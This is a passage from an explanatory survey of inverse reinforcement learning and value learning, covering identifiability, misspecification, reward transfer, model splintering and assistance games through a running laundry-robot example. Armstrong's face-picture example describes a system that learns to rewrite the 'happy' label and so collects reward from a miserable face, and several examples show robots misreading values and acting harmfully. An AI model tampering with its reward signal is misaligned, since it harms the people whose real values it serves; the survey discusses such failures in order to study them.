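The same theorem applies when people judge one another, yet they manage fairly well. Nobody who finds a musty load in Ruth's washing machine thinks she wanted it that way. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a person's value or mistake, and these assumptions cannot be learned from behaviour alone. The two researchers hope that a few such assumptions would let an AI infer the rest from data.

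The way a person reaches a decision is one possible source of assumptions for inferring their values from their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob is betting as if his were stronger, and she calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have worked out from his confidence that she will probably lose. She calls in both cases, but an observer who could see her reasoning could tell which she wanted. The observer would still have to know which of her thoughts were about the cards and which were about Bob, and that is hard to establish in a brain.

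People only partly share the assumptions they use to infer values from behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a study of a famous gambling puzzle in which people disagreed about which choice was rational. Some participants changed their minds after hearing an argument. A designer who takes normative assumptions from people therefore has to choose which people to ask, and when.

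In practice, researchers usually assume noisy rationality. In its standard form, the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × Q), where Q is how good the action is for the person in the long run and β measures how reliably they choose well. If β is 1 and the dryer's Q is 1 higher than the balcony's, Ruth will use the dryer about 73 per cent of the time. In an interview with Daniel Filan, Rohin Shah defended the model as a reasonable default because it allows for any action and makes better actions more likely, though he accepted that it treats systematic mistakes, like Tomas's, as preferences.

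A more specific model can go wrong too. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but underestimates the work and misses the deadline after several late nights. An AI that instead blamed the delay on a weakness for immediate pleasures might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so they could enjoy writing it again.

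### Learning the mistakes from known goals

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of choosing it in advance. They assumed a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. Since the reversed pair still fits under that assumption, they added one of two further assumptions. In one version, the learner is given the person's goals in some of the tasks, learns the planner from those and then uses it to infer the goals in the rest. In the other, the learner is given no goals, but they assumed the person is close to optimal, so the learner starts with a planner that imitates perfect planning and adjusts it to fit the person's behaviour.

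The test used simulated people moving around small grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Of the twelve kinds of simulated people, some gave in to nearby temptations, some could not see distant rewards, and some misjudged the risk of slipping. Half the kinds also made random errors. A neural network served as the planner. The score was the share of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would earn by following the inferred reward function.

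| What the learner assumed about the person | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plans perfectly | 67.0% |
| Is noisily rational | 79.7% |
| Plans as in tasks whose goals are known | 89.5% |
| Is close to optimal, with the planner then adjusted to fit | 86.4% |
| Plans the same way in every task, and nothing else | 2.6% |

The result in the last row is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The network learned planners and reward functions that together reproduced the behaviour, but the reward functions were nearly arbitrary.

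Learning the planner lowered performance, because the neural network only approximated good planning. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact planner scored 98.1 per cent and the learned ones about 87 per cent. Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. But in their full results, the exact planner scored only 8.7 per cent on some of the people who made random errors, and averaged 71.9 per cent over all twelve kinds of people, well below the learned planners. It did best with people who were biased but never random. In these grids, a person who eventually reaches the best square reveals most of what the learner needs, so biases did less damage than they might elsewhere.

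The assumption that a person plans in the same way across tasks is also hard to define. Shah told Filan that he could not write a formal definition, since a planner that behaves differently in every environment is technically still one planner. In practice he relied on neural networks' tendency to find simple functions. Shah and colleagues also note that real people may have different habits for different tasks.

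The alien learner would benefit from watching people whose goals are already known. Its owners could offer water to ten people who had just crossed a desert. If only two refused, the odds would be 4,096 to 1 in favour of the human habit over the alien one, and the learner could then read Ruth's refusals correctly. The owners would already have to know that thirsty people want water, and to assume that people refuse water and steam irons in the same way. Filan suggests paying people in lottery tickets as a more general source of known goals. For anyone who maximises expected utility and prefers a ticket to nothing, two tickets are exactly twice as good as one.

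A bias can even be useful if the learner models it correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), rewards of unknown size lie beyond a hole, some up and some down. A rational person walks away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, which reveals which one is larger. But treating a biased person as noisily rational can harm the inference more than the bias itself does.

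### Inferring some values from others

A learner with a perfect model of Ruth's planning would still see only a small part of what she cares about. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx points out that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, though he has never had the chance to show it. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting such values the value generalization problem. Statistics about other people help with recommending music, but they are least reliable for events that have never happened, such as new kinds of catastrophe.

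His solution is that people value most things for the sake of other things, so a learner can infer one value from another. If an AI knows that Miriam wants to avoid flu and believes that vaccination helps, it can infer that she wants to be vaccinated. If it sees her getting vaccinated, it can reason in the other direction. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome *o* as

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

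where r(o) is how much the person values *o* for itself, and Impact(o, xᵢ) is the difference that *o* makes, in the person's own view, to the expected value of another outcome xᵢ. Suppose that flu is worth −100 to Miriam, that she puts her risk at 5 per cent with the vaccine and 15 per cent without it, and that she dislikes the needle by 3. The vaccine's impact is then 10 and its total value to her is 7. If she came to believe that the vaccine did nothing, its value would fall to −3, although she would care about flu as much as before. A learner that recorded only "Miriam likes being vaccinated" would not predict this change.

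The proposal greatly reduces how much an AI has to learn from behaviour, and it plausibly explains why nobody needs data on Macron's cousin. The theorem still applies, because the formula holds even if the sign of every value is reversed. The proposal therefore needs a separate reason to believe that people generally pursue what they value. De Font-Reaulx assumes this, as people do when they interpret one another.

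### How wrong the model of people can be

*Misspecification* is a mismatch between the learner's model of people and how they behave. Every model of people has some, so a designer needs to know whether a small mismatch leads to a small error in the learned values.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that when actions vary continuously, as with steering, any set of observations could have come from a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose reward function is very different from the inferred one. Their proof constructs a person who deviates from the model at precisely the actions the learner observed, which they think is unlikely in practice.

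They then proved a more hopeful result. Write θ\* for the numbers that define the true reward function and θ̃ for the learner's estimate of them. Under a condition called strong log-concavity,

average of ‖θ̃ − θ\*‖² ≤ (2/c) × average of KL(person ‖ model)

The left side is the squared error in the learned values. On the right, KL is a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions, here the person's actual choices and the model's predictions. The constant *c* depends on how sharply behaviour responds to the reward. A model that halves the gap also halves the upper limit on the squared error. Roughly, the condition requires that if an option becomes less appealing as some reward rises, it does not become more appealing again as that reward rises further. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better.

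Hong and colleagues also tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gradually shifted the learner's model from near-perfect play towards the imitation. The inferred reward improved steadily as the model got closer to how people really played. This is encouraging, but the learner had to infer only one number, the horizontal position of the pad. Hong and colleagues warn that the condition fails in a simple navigation problem, where anyone relying on the bound could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

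Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors the standard models tolerate. A learner that assumes perfect planning tolerates none. A learner that assumes noisy rationality can still find the person's best policy as long as the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often. If it has to rank all policies correctly, it can be wrong only about how noisy the person is. None of the standard models tolerates an error about the dynamics or about the *discount rate*, the factor by which a person values a reward less for each step of delay. The robot would make an error of this kind if it did not know that Ruth had a false belief about the dryer's electricity use.

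Skalse and Abate had presumed that a small error in the discount rate would do little harm. Two years later, in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that it can do a great deal. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, when two functions rank all policies in the same way, to 1, when they rank them in opposite ways. However small the error in the discount rate, the learned reward function may be at least 0.5 from the true one, which they describe as nearly orthogonal.

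Suppose a deal gives Ruth 90 today and takes 100 from her tomorrow. If she values tomorrow at 0.9 of today, the deal is worth nothing to her. A robot that assumes a rate of 0.9 can therefore add a million such deals to her reward function without changing its predictions of what she will do. If her real rate is 0.91, each deal is worth −1 to her, and a million of them outweigh everything else she cares about.

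Skalse and Abate also proved that no model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward function is safe against small errors in the observed policy. Suppose β is 1 and drying shirts on a rack is better for Ruth than the balcony by 0.01. She will then choose the rack 50.25 per cent of the time, compared with 49.75 per cent if the balcony were better by the same amount. The robot would need tens of thousands of observations to tell these opposite preferences apart. Confusing them is harmless if Ruth barely cares, but someone who cares a lot and chooses very erratically would look the same.

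Skalse and Abate criticise how Hong and colleagues measure error. By that measure, doubling every number in a reward function moves it a long way, even though the same policies are still better, and a reward function with tiny numbers is very close to its exact opposite. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true of real data.

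These results are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that nobody can guarantee a good answer, while Hong and colleagues show that the answer was good in some tasks. The difference may lie in how many reward functions the learner has to consider. Skalse and Abate note that the problem with the discount rate disappears if a designer allows only reward functions that reward a single step. Lunar Lander, with its one unknown number, is similarly restricted. A designer can make a learner safer by restricting what it may conclude, but then has to be sure that the person's real values are among the options. That is plausible for tasks like Lunar Lander or laundry, but much less so for everything a person values.

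### People who are still finding out what they want

All these models assume that people know what they want, even if they pursue it badly. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops that assumption. A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which someone repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, whose average payoffs they do not know. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, the robot pulls that arm or a different one, and the person experiences the payoff. The robot sees only the requests.

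If a person knows their own preferences and errs only at random, the robot can choose whichever option the person has asked for most often, and it will make only a limited number of mistakes on average, however long it works. The same strategy can fail with a person who is still learning what they prefer. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether she prefers towels dried in the dryer or on the balcony. Her first balcony towel comes in stiff on a windless day, so she asks for the dryer from then on. The robot counts her requests, infers that she prefers the dryer and never hangs up a towel again, so she never finds out that she would usually have preferred the balcony. Chan and colleagues proved that this kind of lock-in happens with positive probability when the person always asks for whatever has seemed best so far.

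The robot can prevent this by trying every arm now and then, but less often over time, and otherwise following the person's most frequent request. If the person asks most often for whatever has worked best so far, the robot and the person will eventually settle on the best arm. In Ruth's case, the robot helps by making her try the balcony again.

They also found that people who learn better are not always easier to help. Someone acting alone who stays with an arm after a good result and switches after a bad one will keep switching away from the best arm forever. But when results are simply good or bad, each of that person's requests reveals exactly how the last one turned out, so a robot can use the requests to do as well as the best possible learner who sees every payoff. This works only if the robot correctly assumes that the person is following this strategy. If Ruth asked for the balcony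 out of curiosity, the robot would wrongly infer that the dryer had given a bad result.

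## Checking whether learned values hold in a different environment

A learner can have the right model of how a person plans and still learn a reward function that works in only one place. Suppose the robot knows that Ruth has no systematic biases and errs only at random. It watches her until it can predict how often she makes each choice in her flat. Then she moves, and the robot has to plan for the new flat with the reward function it learned in the old one. The reward function is *transferable* if the policy it leads to in the new flat is still good by Ruth's true values.

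The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that a model fitted to people's behaviour under one government policy will mislead anyone who uses it to predict the effects of another, because people behave differently when the rules change. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a new tax on financial trades, whose effect nobody can work out without knowing what investors want from trading. Researchers usually learn a reward function, rather than copy behaviour, because the reward function should still apply after such a change.

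### Potential shaping

A simplified version of Ruth's laundry has two situations, wet shirts and dry shirts. When the shirts are dry, she wears them, which gives her a reward of 10, and by the next day they are washed and wet again. When they are wet, she can hang them up, for a reward of 0, or use the dryer, for a reward of −2. In her old flat in July, the shirts are dry the next day either way. She values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 times the same reward today. Because her β is 1 and the two choices differ only by 2 in reward, she hangs the shirts up about 88 per cent of the time.

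In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described *potential shaping*, a way of changing a reward function that leaves the best policy as it was. Choose any function Φ that gives each situation a number. Then replace the reward r with

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s)

where s′ is the next situation, E is the average over what it might be, and γ is the discount rate, 0.9 in this case. The person gets a bonus for moving into a situation and pays it back one step later, on leaving. Let Φ be 10 for dry shirts and 0 for wet ones.

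| | True reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hang the wet shirts up | 0 | 9 |
| Use the dryer | −2 | 7 |
| Wear the dry shirts | 10 | 0 |

According to the shaped numbers, Ruth values drying shirts highly and wearing them not at all. In both columns, a load that she hangs up and then wears is still worth 9 in today's terms, and the dryer is worse by 2, so the two columns predict the same behaviour in the old flat.

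Now she moves to the damp flat, where shirts hung in the hall have only a one in ten chance of being dry the next day. Under her true rewards, always using the dryer is worth 36.8 and always hanging the shirts up is worth 8.3. Under the shaped rewards, the dryer is still worth 36.8, but hanging them up is worth 82.6 because a robot collects 9 each time it rehangs the same wet shirts. A robot using the shaped rewards would therefore rehang them every morning instead of using the dryer.

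The bonus of 9 is wrong for the damp flat, where it should be 0.9. The 9 came from multiplying 0.9 by the 10 points for dry shirts, when hanging them up was certain to dry them. If the robot had tied the bonus to the state the shirts actually ended up in, the bonus would have adjusted automatically, and Ng and his colleagues proved that a bonus of this kind does no harm in any environment. But a learner that stores one number for each situation and action has averaged over the weather in July and keeps no record of doing so.

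### What one person in one environment can settle

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much freedom is left. They assume a version of noisy rationality in which the person maximises reward plus a small bonus, called entropy, for keeping their choices varied. Write π(a|s) for the probability that the person takes action a in situation s, and v(s) for how good that situation is for them in the long run. With the noise set to the standard level,

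r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × E[v(s′)]

For any policy and any v, this is the only reward function that fits. The person's choices don't limit v.

Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With 20 situations and 5 actions, a reward function consists of 100 numbers. The probabilities of the five actions in each situation add up to one, so a perfect record of the person's choices provides only four independent numbers per situation, or 80 in all. That leaves 20 free numbers, one for each situation, however long the person is observed. In technical terms, the reward is *identifiable* only up to shaping.

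A learner has to choose the free numbers. Cao and colleagues note that many popular IRL methods tacitly make v the same everywhere, which in effect assumes that the person never looks ahead. For Ruth, this would give a reward of −0.13 for hanging the shirts up, −2.13 for the dryer and 0 for wearing them. The robot would conclude that she dislikes the dryer and hardly minds whether her shirts are ever dry, so in the damp flat it would leave them in the hall.

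One way to exclude shaped rewards is to allow only reward functions that depend on the situation and not on the action. Shaping normally breaks this rule because different actions lead to different situations and so earn different bonuses. The rule works only if the actions have sufficiently different consequences. In Ruth's old flat they don't, since hanging the shirts up and using the dryer both lead to dry shirts. Her true reward also breaks the rule, because using the dryer lowers it by 2. A robot limited to such reward functions would wrongly predict that she uses the dryer half the time. The designer could fix this by describing situations in more detail, for example by including the electricity meter reading, so that the two actions lead to different situations. The method therefore depends on someone having listed everything that matters to Ruth as a feature of the situation.

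### Watching the same goals under two sets of dynamics

The other solution is to watch someone pursue the same goals in a second environment. In the damp flat, Ruth's true rewards predict that she will use the dryer about 96 per cent of the time, while the shaped rewards predict less than once in a thousand loads. Watching her there for a week would show which rewards are correct.

Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general. If two people have the same reward function but their dynamics or discount rates differ enough, their behaviour determines the reward function up to an additive constant. The constant doesn't matter because it changes the value of every policy equally. Their result also implies that, with enough actions, there may be no single reward function that explains both people's behaviour. In that case, the designer knows that the two people want different things or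 that the model of how they plan is wrong.

Rolland and colleagues turned "differ enough" into something that a designer can compute. Let n be the number of situations. Each environment brings n unknown numbers, the long-run values of its situations, which makes 2n in all. Each pair of a situation and an action supplies one equation, because both environments must give the same reward for it. The equations can never fix the harmless constant, so the most they can do is to settle 2n − 1 of the unknowns. The reward is identifiable exactly when they do:

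rank [ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ] = 2n − 1

The matrix has a block of rows for each action a, and T¹ₐ and T²ₐ contain the probabilities of each next situation in the two environments. The rank is the number of independent equations. Ruth's two flats give three equations, one each for hanging up, drying by machine and wearing. All three are independent, so the rank meets the requirement of 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

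Rolland and colleagues suggest that one person is enough if their environment changes over time while their goals stay the same, which avoids the difficulty of finding two people with identical values. Ruth's balcony, for example, has different dynamics in January and July. The weak point is the assumption that her goals stay the same, because after a year in a damp flat she may care less about crisp shirts.

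Rolland and colleagues proved that a learner can't fully identify a person's values, however many environments it sees, if some part of the situation changes regardless of what the person does, as the weather and the stock market do. The robot could assume that Ruth loves or hates rain to any degree without changing its predictions of her behaviour, because it rains as much whatever she does. This gap is harmless as long as the robot can't influence the rain either. But an AI powerful enough to change the weather would need to know how Ruth feels about rain, and her behaviour wouldn't have shown it.

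A learned reward function can often be used in a new environment without being fully identified. A reward function learned in two environments is safe to use in a third exactly when observing the person there would add no new information, and Rolland and colleagues give a rank condition for this too. They tested it on a grid of 100 squares where wind pushes the agent about. The learner never identified the reward, but after it had watched experts under four wind patterns, a fifth added no information, and the learned reward gave the best policy under new winds. They also studied a standard economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates by chance. Two versions of the firm gave only 552 of the 799 independent equations needed for full identification, but the learned reward still predicted the firm's behaviour in a third version with fluctuations at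 least fifteen times as large. When they told the learner that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment, it recovered all three weights exactly.

### A reversed reward that nearly fits

All of this assumes that the learner knows the person's policy perfectly, but a real learner has a limited number of observations. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses a small example to show that two environments can pass the rank test and the learner can still infer a reward that is the exact opposite of the true one.

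Their example has two situations and two actions. Applied to the laundry, the situations are "damp" and "dry", and the actions are "shut the window" and "open the window". Ruth's true reward is 1 on a dry day and 0 on a damp one, and γ is 0.9. The learned reward is the negative of this, −1 on a dry day and 0 on a damp one.

1. In environment A, tomorrow is damp with probability 0.75 whatever Ruth does with the window. She has no reason to prefer either action, so she tosses a coin. The reversed reward predicts a coin toss as well, and fits perfectly.
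2. In environment B, tomorrow is damp with probability 0.25, again whatever she does, with one exception. If today is damp and she shuts the window, the probability rises by a small amount β (not the β that measures how reliably people choose). Say that it is 0.01. The advantage of opening the window is then about 0.9 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.009, and she opens it on 50.2 per cent of damp days. The reversed reward predicts 49.8 per cent. Telling these apart would take tens of thousands of damp days, which is more than a lifetime.
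3. The two environments pass the rank test for any β above zero. The determinant that decides the matter is β × γ × (1 − γ), or 0.0009 here. It is not zero, and the test asks for nothing else.
4. In a third environment the window matters a great deal. Dry days stay dry for ever. A damp day leads to another damp day if the window is shut and to a dry one if it is open. The robot, which believes that Ruth likes damp, keeps the window shut.

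A rough calculation without the entropy bonus shows how much she loses. Permanent dryness is worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. If she starts dry, she gets 10 under any policy. If she starts damp, opening the window gets her 0.9 × 10 = 9, and keeping it shut gets her nothing. If both starts are equally likely, the best policy is worth 9.5 on average and the robot's is worth 5.0, so she loses 4.5. With the entropy bonus included, the loss is about 4.81, the figure that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report. Their printed formula for the third environment seems to contain a slip, since it describes slightly different dynamics from those used here, for which the loss would be about 1.14.

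Environments A and B are almost the same for learning what Ruth wants, because her actions make next to no difference in either. They differ mainly in weather, with one damp three days in four and the other only one day in four. A builder who tested a robot in flats that varied in size, climate and furniture could wrongly treat those flats as different environments for learning, if none of that variety changed what the robot's owner could achieve by acting differently.

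### Measuring how different two environments are

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no rank test with a measure of degree, the *principal angles* between two environments. Each possible reward function can be treated as a point in a space. Evidence from one environment narrows the true reward function down to a flat sheet of points, which are all shaped versions of one another. Evidence from a second environment gives another sheet, and the true reward function lies where the two cross. Limited data blurs both sheets. The region where the blurred sheets overlap is small if they cross at right angles, but long and thin if they are nearly parallel, so points at its far end may be nowhere near the true reward function.

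The smallest principal angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward has no detectable effect in any environment. The next angle, θ₂, determines how well two environments together identify the reward. The error in the learned reward can be as large as the blur divided by sin(θ₂/2), which is 1.4 times the blur at 90 degrees and 115 times at one degree. In the window example, θ₂ shrinks towards zero as β does.

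They prove two theorems about transfer. Suppose a learner has watched two experts, each in a different environment, and both score close to the best possible under the reward it has learned. The policy that is optimal for this learned reward in any other environment then falls short of the best possible true reward by at most a constant times the experts' shortfall under the learned reward, divided by sin²(θ₂/2). Observing experts in two sufficiently different environments is therefore enough to limit the shortfall in all others.

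The other theorem covers a learner that has watched one expert in one environment. The reward function it learns transfers to environments close to the original, meaning that the largest principal angle is small. Part of the possible loss depends on this angle alone, so observing the same person in the same place for longer does not remove it. A robot that has only seen Ruth's old flat can probably cope with a slightly weaker dryer, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a flat with no balcony.

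The constants in these theorems are too large for anyone to certify a robot with them. With two actions, a discount rate of 0.9, rewards no larger than 1 and the standard level of noise, just two of the factors in the constant for two experts multiply to about two trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case, and leave open whether the bounds could be much tighter. The theorems are still useful for showing which quantities matter. They also show that reliable people are harder to learn from. If Ruth never used the dryer, the robot could not tell whether she disliked it by 2 or by 200, and that difference might change what it should do in another flat.

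Their experiment broadly supports this. They simulated two experts on a windy grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind, then tested the learned reward under a south wind and on a calm grid where the controls worked differently. They varied the wind strength from 0.01 to 1 and the number of demonstrations from a thousand to a million. Stronger winds made the two training environments more different, as measured by θ₂, and the reward transferred better to both tests.

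### Choosing which environments to watch

A designer can often influence which environments the learner observes demonstrations in. A robotics laboratory can change the weight or friction of an object in minutes, while each demonstration takes a skilled person's time. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) ask which environments a learner should pick to learn a transferable reward from as few demonstrations as possible.

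The method begins with a warm-up in which the learner watches the expert in each available environment in turn to form a rough estimate of the reward. The learner then requests each new demonstration in the environment where the best policy depends most on the parts of the reward it still knows little about. This is also where acting on the current estimate could go most wrong. The worst loss across the available environments falls roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds. This rate does not depend on how many environments there are, so adding redundant ones only lengthens the warm-up.

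For an environment outside the list, the bound has a second part that never shrinks. It comes from aspects of the reward that affect the best policy in the new environment but had no effect in any listed one. Choosing better among the listed environments cannot remove this part, so the designer has to add a different kind of environment.

In one set of tests, Villin and colleagues generated ten random environments with 20 situations and 5 actions each and gave every method 100 demonstrations. They then measured the worst loss over a thousand environments the learner had never seen. In "evenly varied" sets, the environments were about equally unlike one another. In "unevenly varied" sets, some were near-duplicates and others were very unlike the rest. The table gives the loss multiplied by 100.

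| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Learn the reward, choosing environments from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Learn the reward, choosing after a warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Learn the reward, taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Learn the reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the behaviour in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

The last two rows don't fully support the usual argument that learned rewards transfer better than copied behaviour. When the learner had seen only one environment, copying the expert's behaviour worked better in new environments than learning the expert's reward function. Learning values did better only when the learner had seen the expert act on them under several sets of dynamics. Choosing environments carefully helped a lot when some revealed more about the reward than others. When all ten revealed the same information,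 it hardly helped, and every method did about equally well.

A test with mazes showed the largest reduction in demonstrations. The learner could choose from a hundred mazes, with three goals of unknown value. It performed as well after 20 demonstrations as it did after 100 when it took the mazes in turn. It often picked unsolvable mazes. In an open maze with every goal walled off, the expert wanders at random, which shows that no ordinary square is worth more than another. A person designing the tests by hand would probably have discarded these mazes.

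The theory requires a longer warm-up than the learner seems to need, and nobody can compute the required length in advance. Villin and colleagues used a third of the demonstrations for the warm-up, but the version without one did better. The results so far cover small environments with a known list of features. The experts were programs that chose exactly as the learner assumed, which is an easier test than using human participants.

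### When the new environment is known, or a second one is out of reach

Sometimes a builder already has data about the place where the AI will work. In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Hao, van der Laan and colleagues consider a learner that has demonstrations from one environment, such as a test track, and records of how another environment, such as city streets, responds to actions. The obvious procedure, learning the reward from the test track and then planning for the streets as if it were correct, carries any error in the reward into the plan.

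They compare this with solving the equations for both environments together, which lets the estimate from the test track keep adjusting while the learner plans for the streets. With unlimited data, both procedures give the same answer. With limited data, the joint procedure removes the direct effect of one important error, the amount by which the estimate fails to satisfy the test track's equations. To a first approximation, a small error of this kind no longer changes the result. Both procedures still have other errors, including those from limited data about the streets. Tests in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

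The joint procedure does not remove the ambiguity that shaping creates. Before it starts, someone has to choose an *anchor*, a rule that sets the average reward in each situation and so picks one reward function out of all the shaped versions. The only thing Ruth can do with dry shirts is wear them, so the anchor alone determines the reward for wearing them. A designer who set it to zero, a common convention, would estimate the wrong reward function very precisely, and the shirts would stay wet in the hall.

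If no second environment is available, the learner must choose how to act given a set of reward functions that fit equally well. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, sort existing methods into three kinds. Some use any reward function that fits, which often fails in experiments. Some choose the policy with the smallest worst-case shortfall across the set, which can be overcautious and hard to compute. Others choose the policy that does best on average. Because a policy's value is linear in the rewards, the learner can do this by averaging the reward functions and planning once with the result, which they call the reward centroid.

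Averaging reward functions requires choosing weights. Lazzati and Metelli show that the natural choice, equal weight for every reward function with values between −1 and 1, makes some behaviours more likely than others before the learner has seen any data. They propose weights that make all behaviours equally likely beforehand, and give a formula for the resulting centroid.

This is a sensible way to act under uncertainty, but it doesn't remove the uncertainty. If the robot gives equal weight to the two columns in Ruth's table, the averaged rewards in the damp flat make hanging the shirts up worth 45.4 and using the dryer worth 36.8, so the robot hangs them up. Hanging them up is worth so much under the shaped column that giving that column half the weight is enough to decide the choice.

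### Features that come apart

The results so far assume that the learner and the designer agree on what the situations are. The robot in the example knows whether a shirt is dry. A real robot would have to learn this from sensors, and it might learn the wrong thing without any shaping. On Ruth's balcony in July, dry shirts are stiff and wet shirts are limp. Every shirt she has been pleased with was both dry and stiff, so "Ruth likes dry shirts" and "Ruth likes stiff shirts" fit her behaviour equally well. Dryness and stiffness no longer go together in January, when wet shirts freeze stiff on the line, or in a flat with a dryer, where dry shirts come out soft.

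Stuart Armstrong, who proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate values from mistakes, discusses this problem in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP. He calls the failure *model splintering*, which happens when the concepts behind a goal stop holding together. *Concept extrapolation* means extending the goal sensibly to the new situation. He puts all such changes on one scale, from whether a car in a new colour is still a car to changes in the basic description of the world.

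Some concepts in physics have clear successors in later theories, while others become ambiguous. Energy and mass were concepts for a Newtonian universe, and each has a clear successor in relativity. Temperature split into two concepts. One is the physical quantity that relates energy to entropy, and the other is the feeling of being hot or cold. Someone whose goal was "keep the room at a pleasant temperature" would have to decide which one they had meant.

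Armstrong gives the example of an AI system that learns from pictures of faces. Every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it, every other face has "sad", and the system is rewarded for "happy" pictures. If the system then learns to change the writing, it can produce a miserable face with the word "happy" on it, and its training doesn't determine whether that picture should earn the reward. A new ability can therefore make a harmless ambiguity harmful. Armstrong proposes that the system should notice that the expression and the word no longer go together, and then generate several candidates for what its reward could mean, one based on the expression and another based on the word.

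There are far too many candidate features. Armstrong describes a set of pictures that each show two zeros or two ones, one digit above the other. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A program could use hundreds, because the upper left curve of one zero is enough to classify every picture. He found that new, unlabeled pictures help narrow down the features. If the program is given many pictures with a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom. If it is given pictures in which the left half of a digit has changed, other features matter. Ruth's robot could likewise learn that stiffness and dryness are separate by handling frozen shirts, before anybody told it which one she cared about.

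The choice between the candidates remains. Armstrong lists several ways to make it, such as relying heavily on human feedback, ruling out any candidate that amounts to tampering with the reward signal, or starting from people's views about what their values ought to be. He does not know which would work and expects some to fail immediately. One hope is that the right candidate will usually be easy to find. An AI that learns from videos of happy people might conclude that its goal is to make more such videos, because that explanation fits the data best. Armstrong thinks that, for any system with a good model of the world, "real people being happy" would rank close behind, far ahead of explanations that involve share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He says he believes this strongly, but he has not proved it.

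He also acknowledges the theory's limits. His mathematical description of how one set of concepts translates into another is so general that he can easily construct cases in which extrapolation succeeds and cases in which it fails. He thinks human values are not pieces of one well-defined function, so there may be no true answer for an extrapolation to reach. He finds history reassuring, because he thinks the declaration that all men are created equal led fairly directly to votes for women. People did extend that value well beyond its first setting, but the example is less reassuring as a model for an AI. Many of the people who first held the value would have rejected the extension, and the people who judge it to be right grew up after it had been accepted.

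## Deciding when the AI knows enough to act

The robot will still be unsure about some of what Ruth wants when it has to do her washing, however carefully the builder chooses the assumptions and environments. The builder can have it learn a reward function, stop learning, and then act on its best estimate, or let it act while it is still learning, so that its actions affect what it learns.

Learning first and acting afterwards was once a rough plan for aligning AI. *Post-mortem'ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes the plan as taking a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, using IRL to recover a reward function that represents human values, and training an AI to maximise it. People recognised that the plan had many problems, and one of them would arise even in Ruth's flat. A robot can learn a lot from how her home looks when it arrives, because she has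 already arranged it to suit herself. The arrangement is especially good evidence about what to leave alone, which people often forget to mention. But a robot that simply maximised the reward function it inferred from the arrangement would have what Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, calls a "status quo bias", a strong preference for keeping the flat as it found it. If it arrived when the laundry basket was full, it might conclude that dirty shirts belong in the basket. Shah would have the robot treat the inference as a starting belief and update it through further contact with the person.

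### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (CIRL), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), presents the best-known formal model of learning while acting. The robot in this model maximises the person's reward function, whatever that turns out to be. It does not adopt the function as its own, because a robot that did so after watching people get coffee in the morning would want coffee for itself.

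They call the model a CIRL game, and later papers call it an *assistance game*. At the start, chance picks the person's preferences, written θ, from a set of possibilities whose probabilities both players know. The person sees θ and the robot does not. At each step both players see the situation s, choose an action each, and see what the other did. Both then receive the same reward,

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

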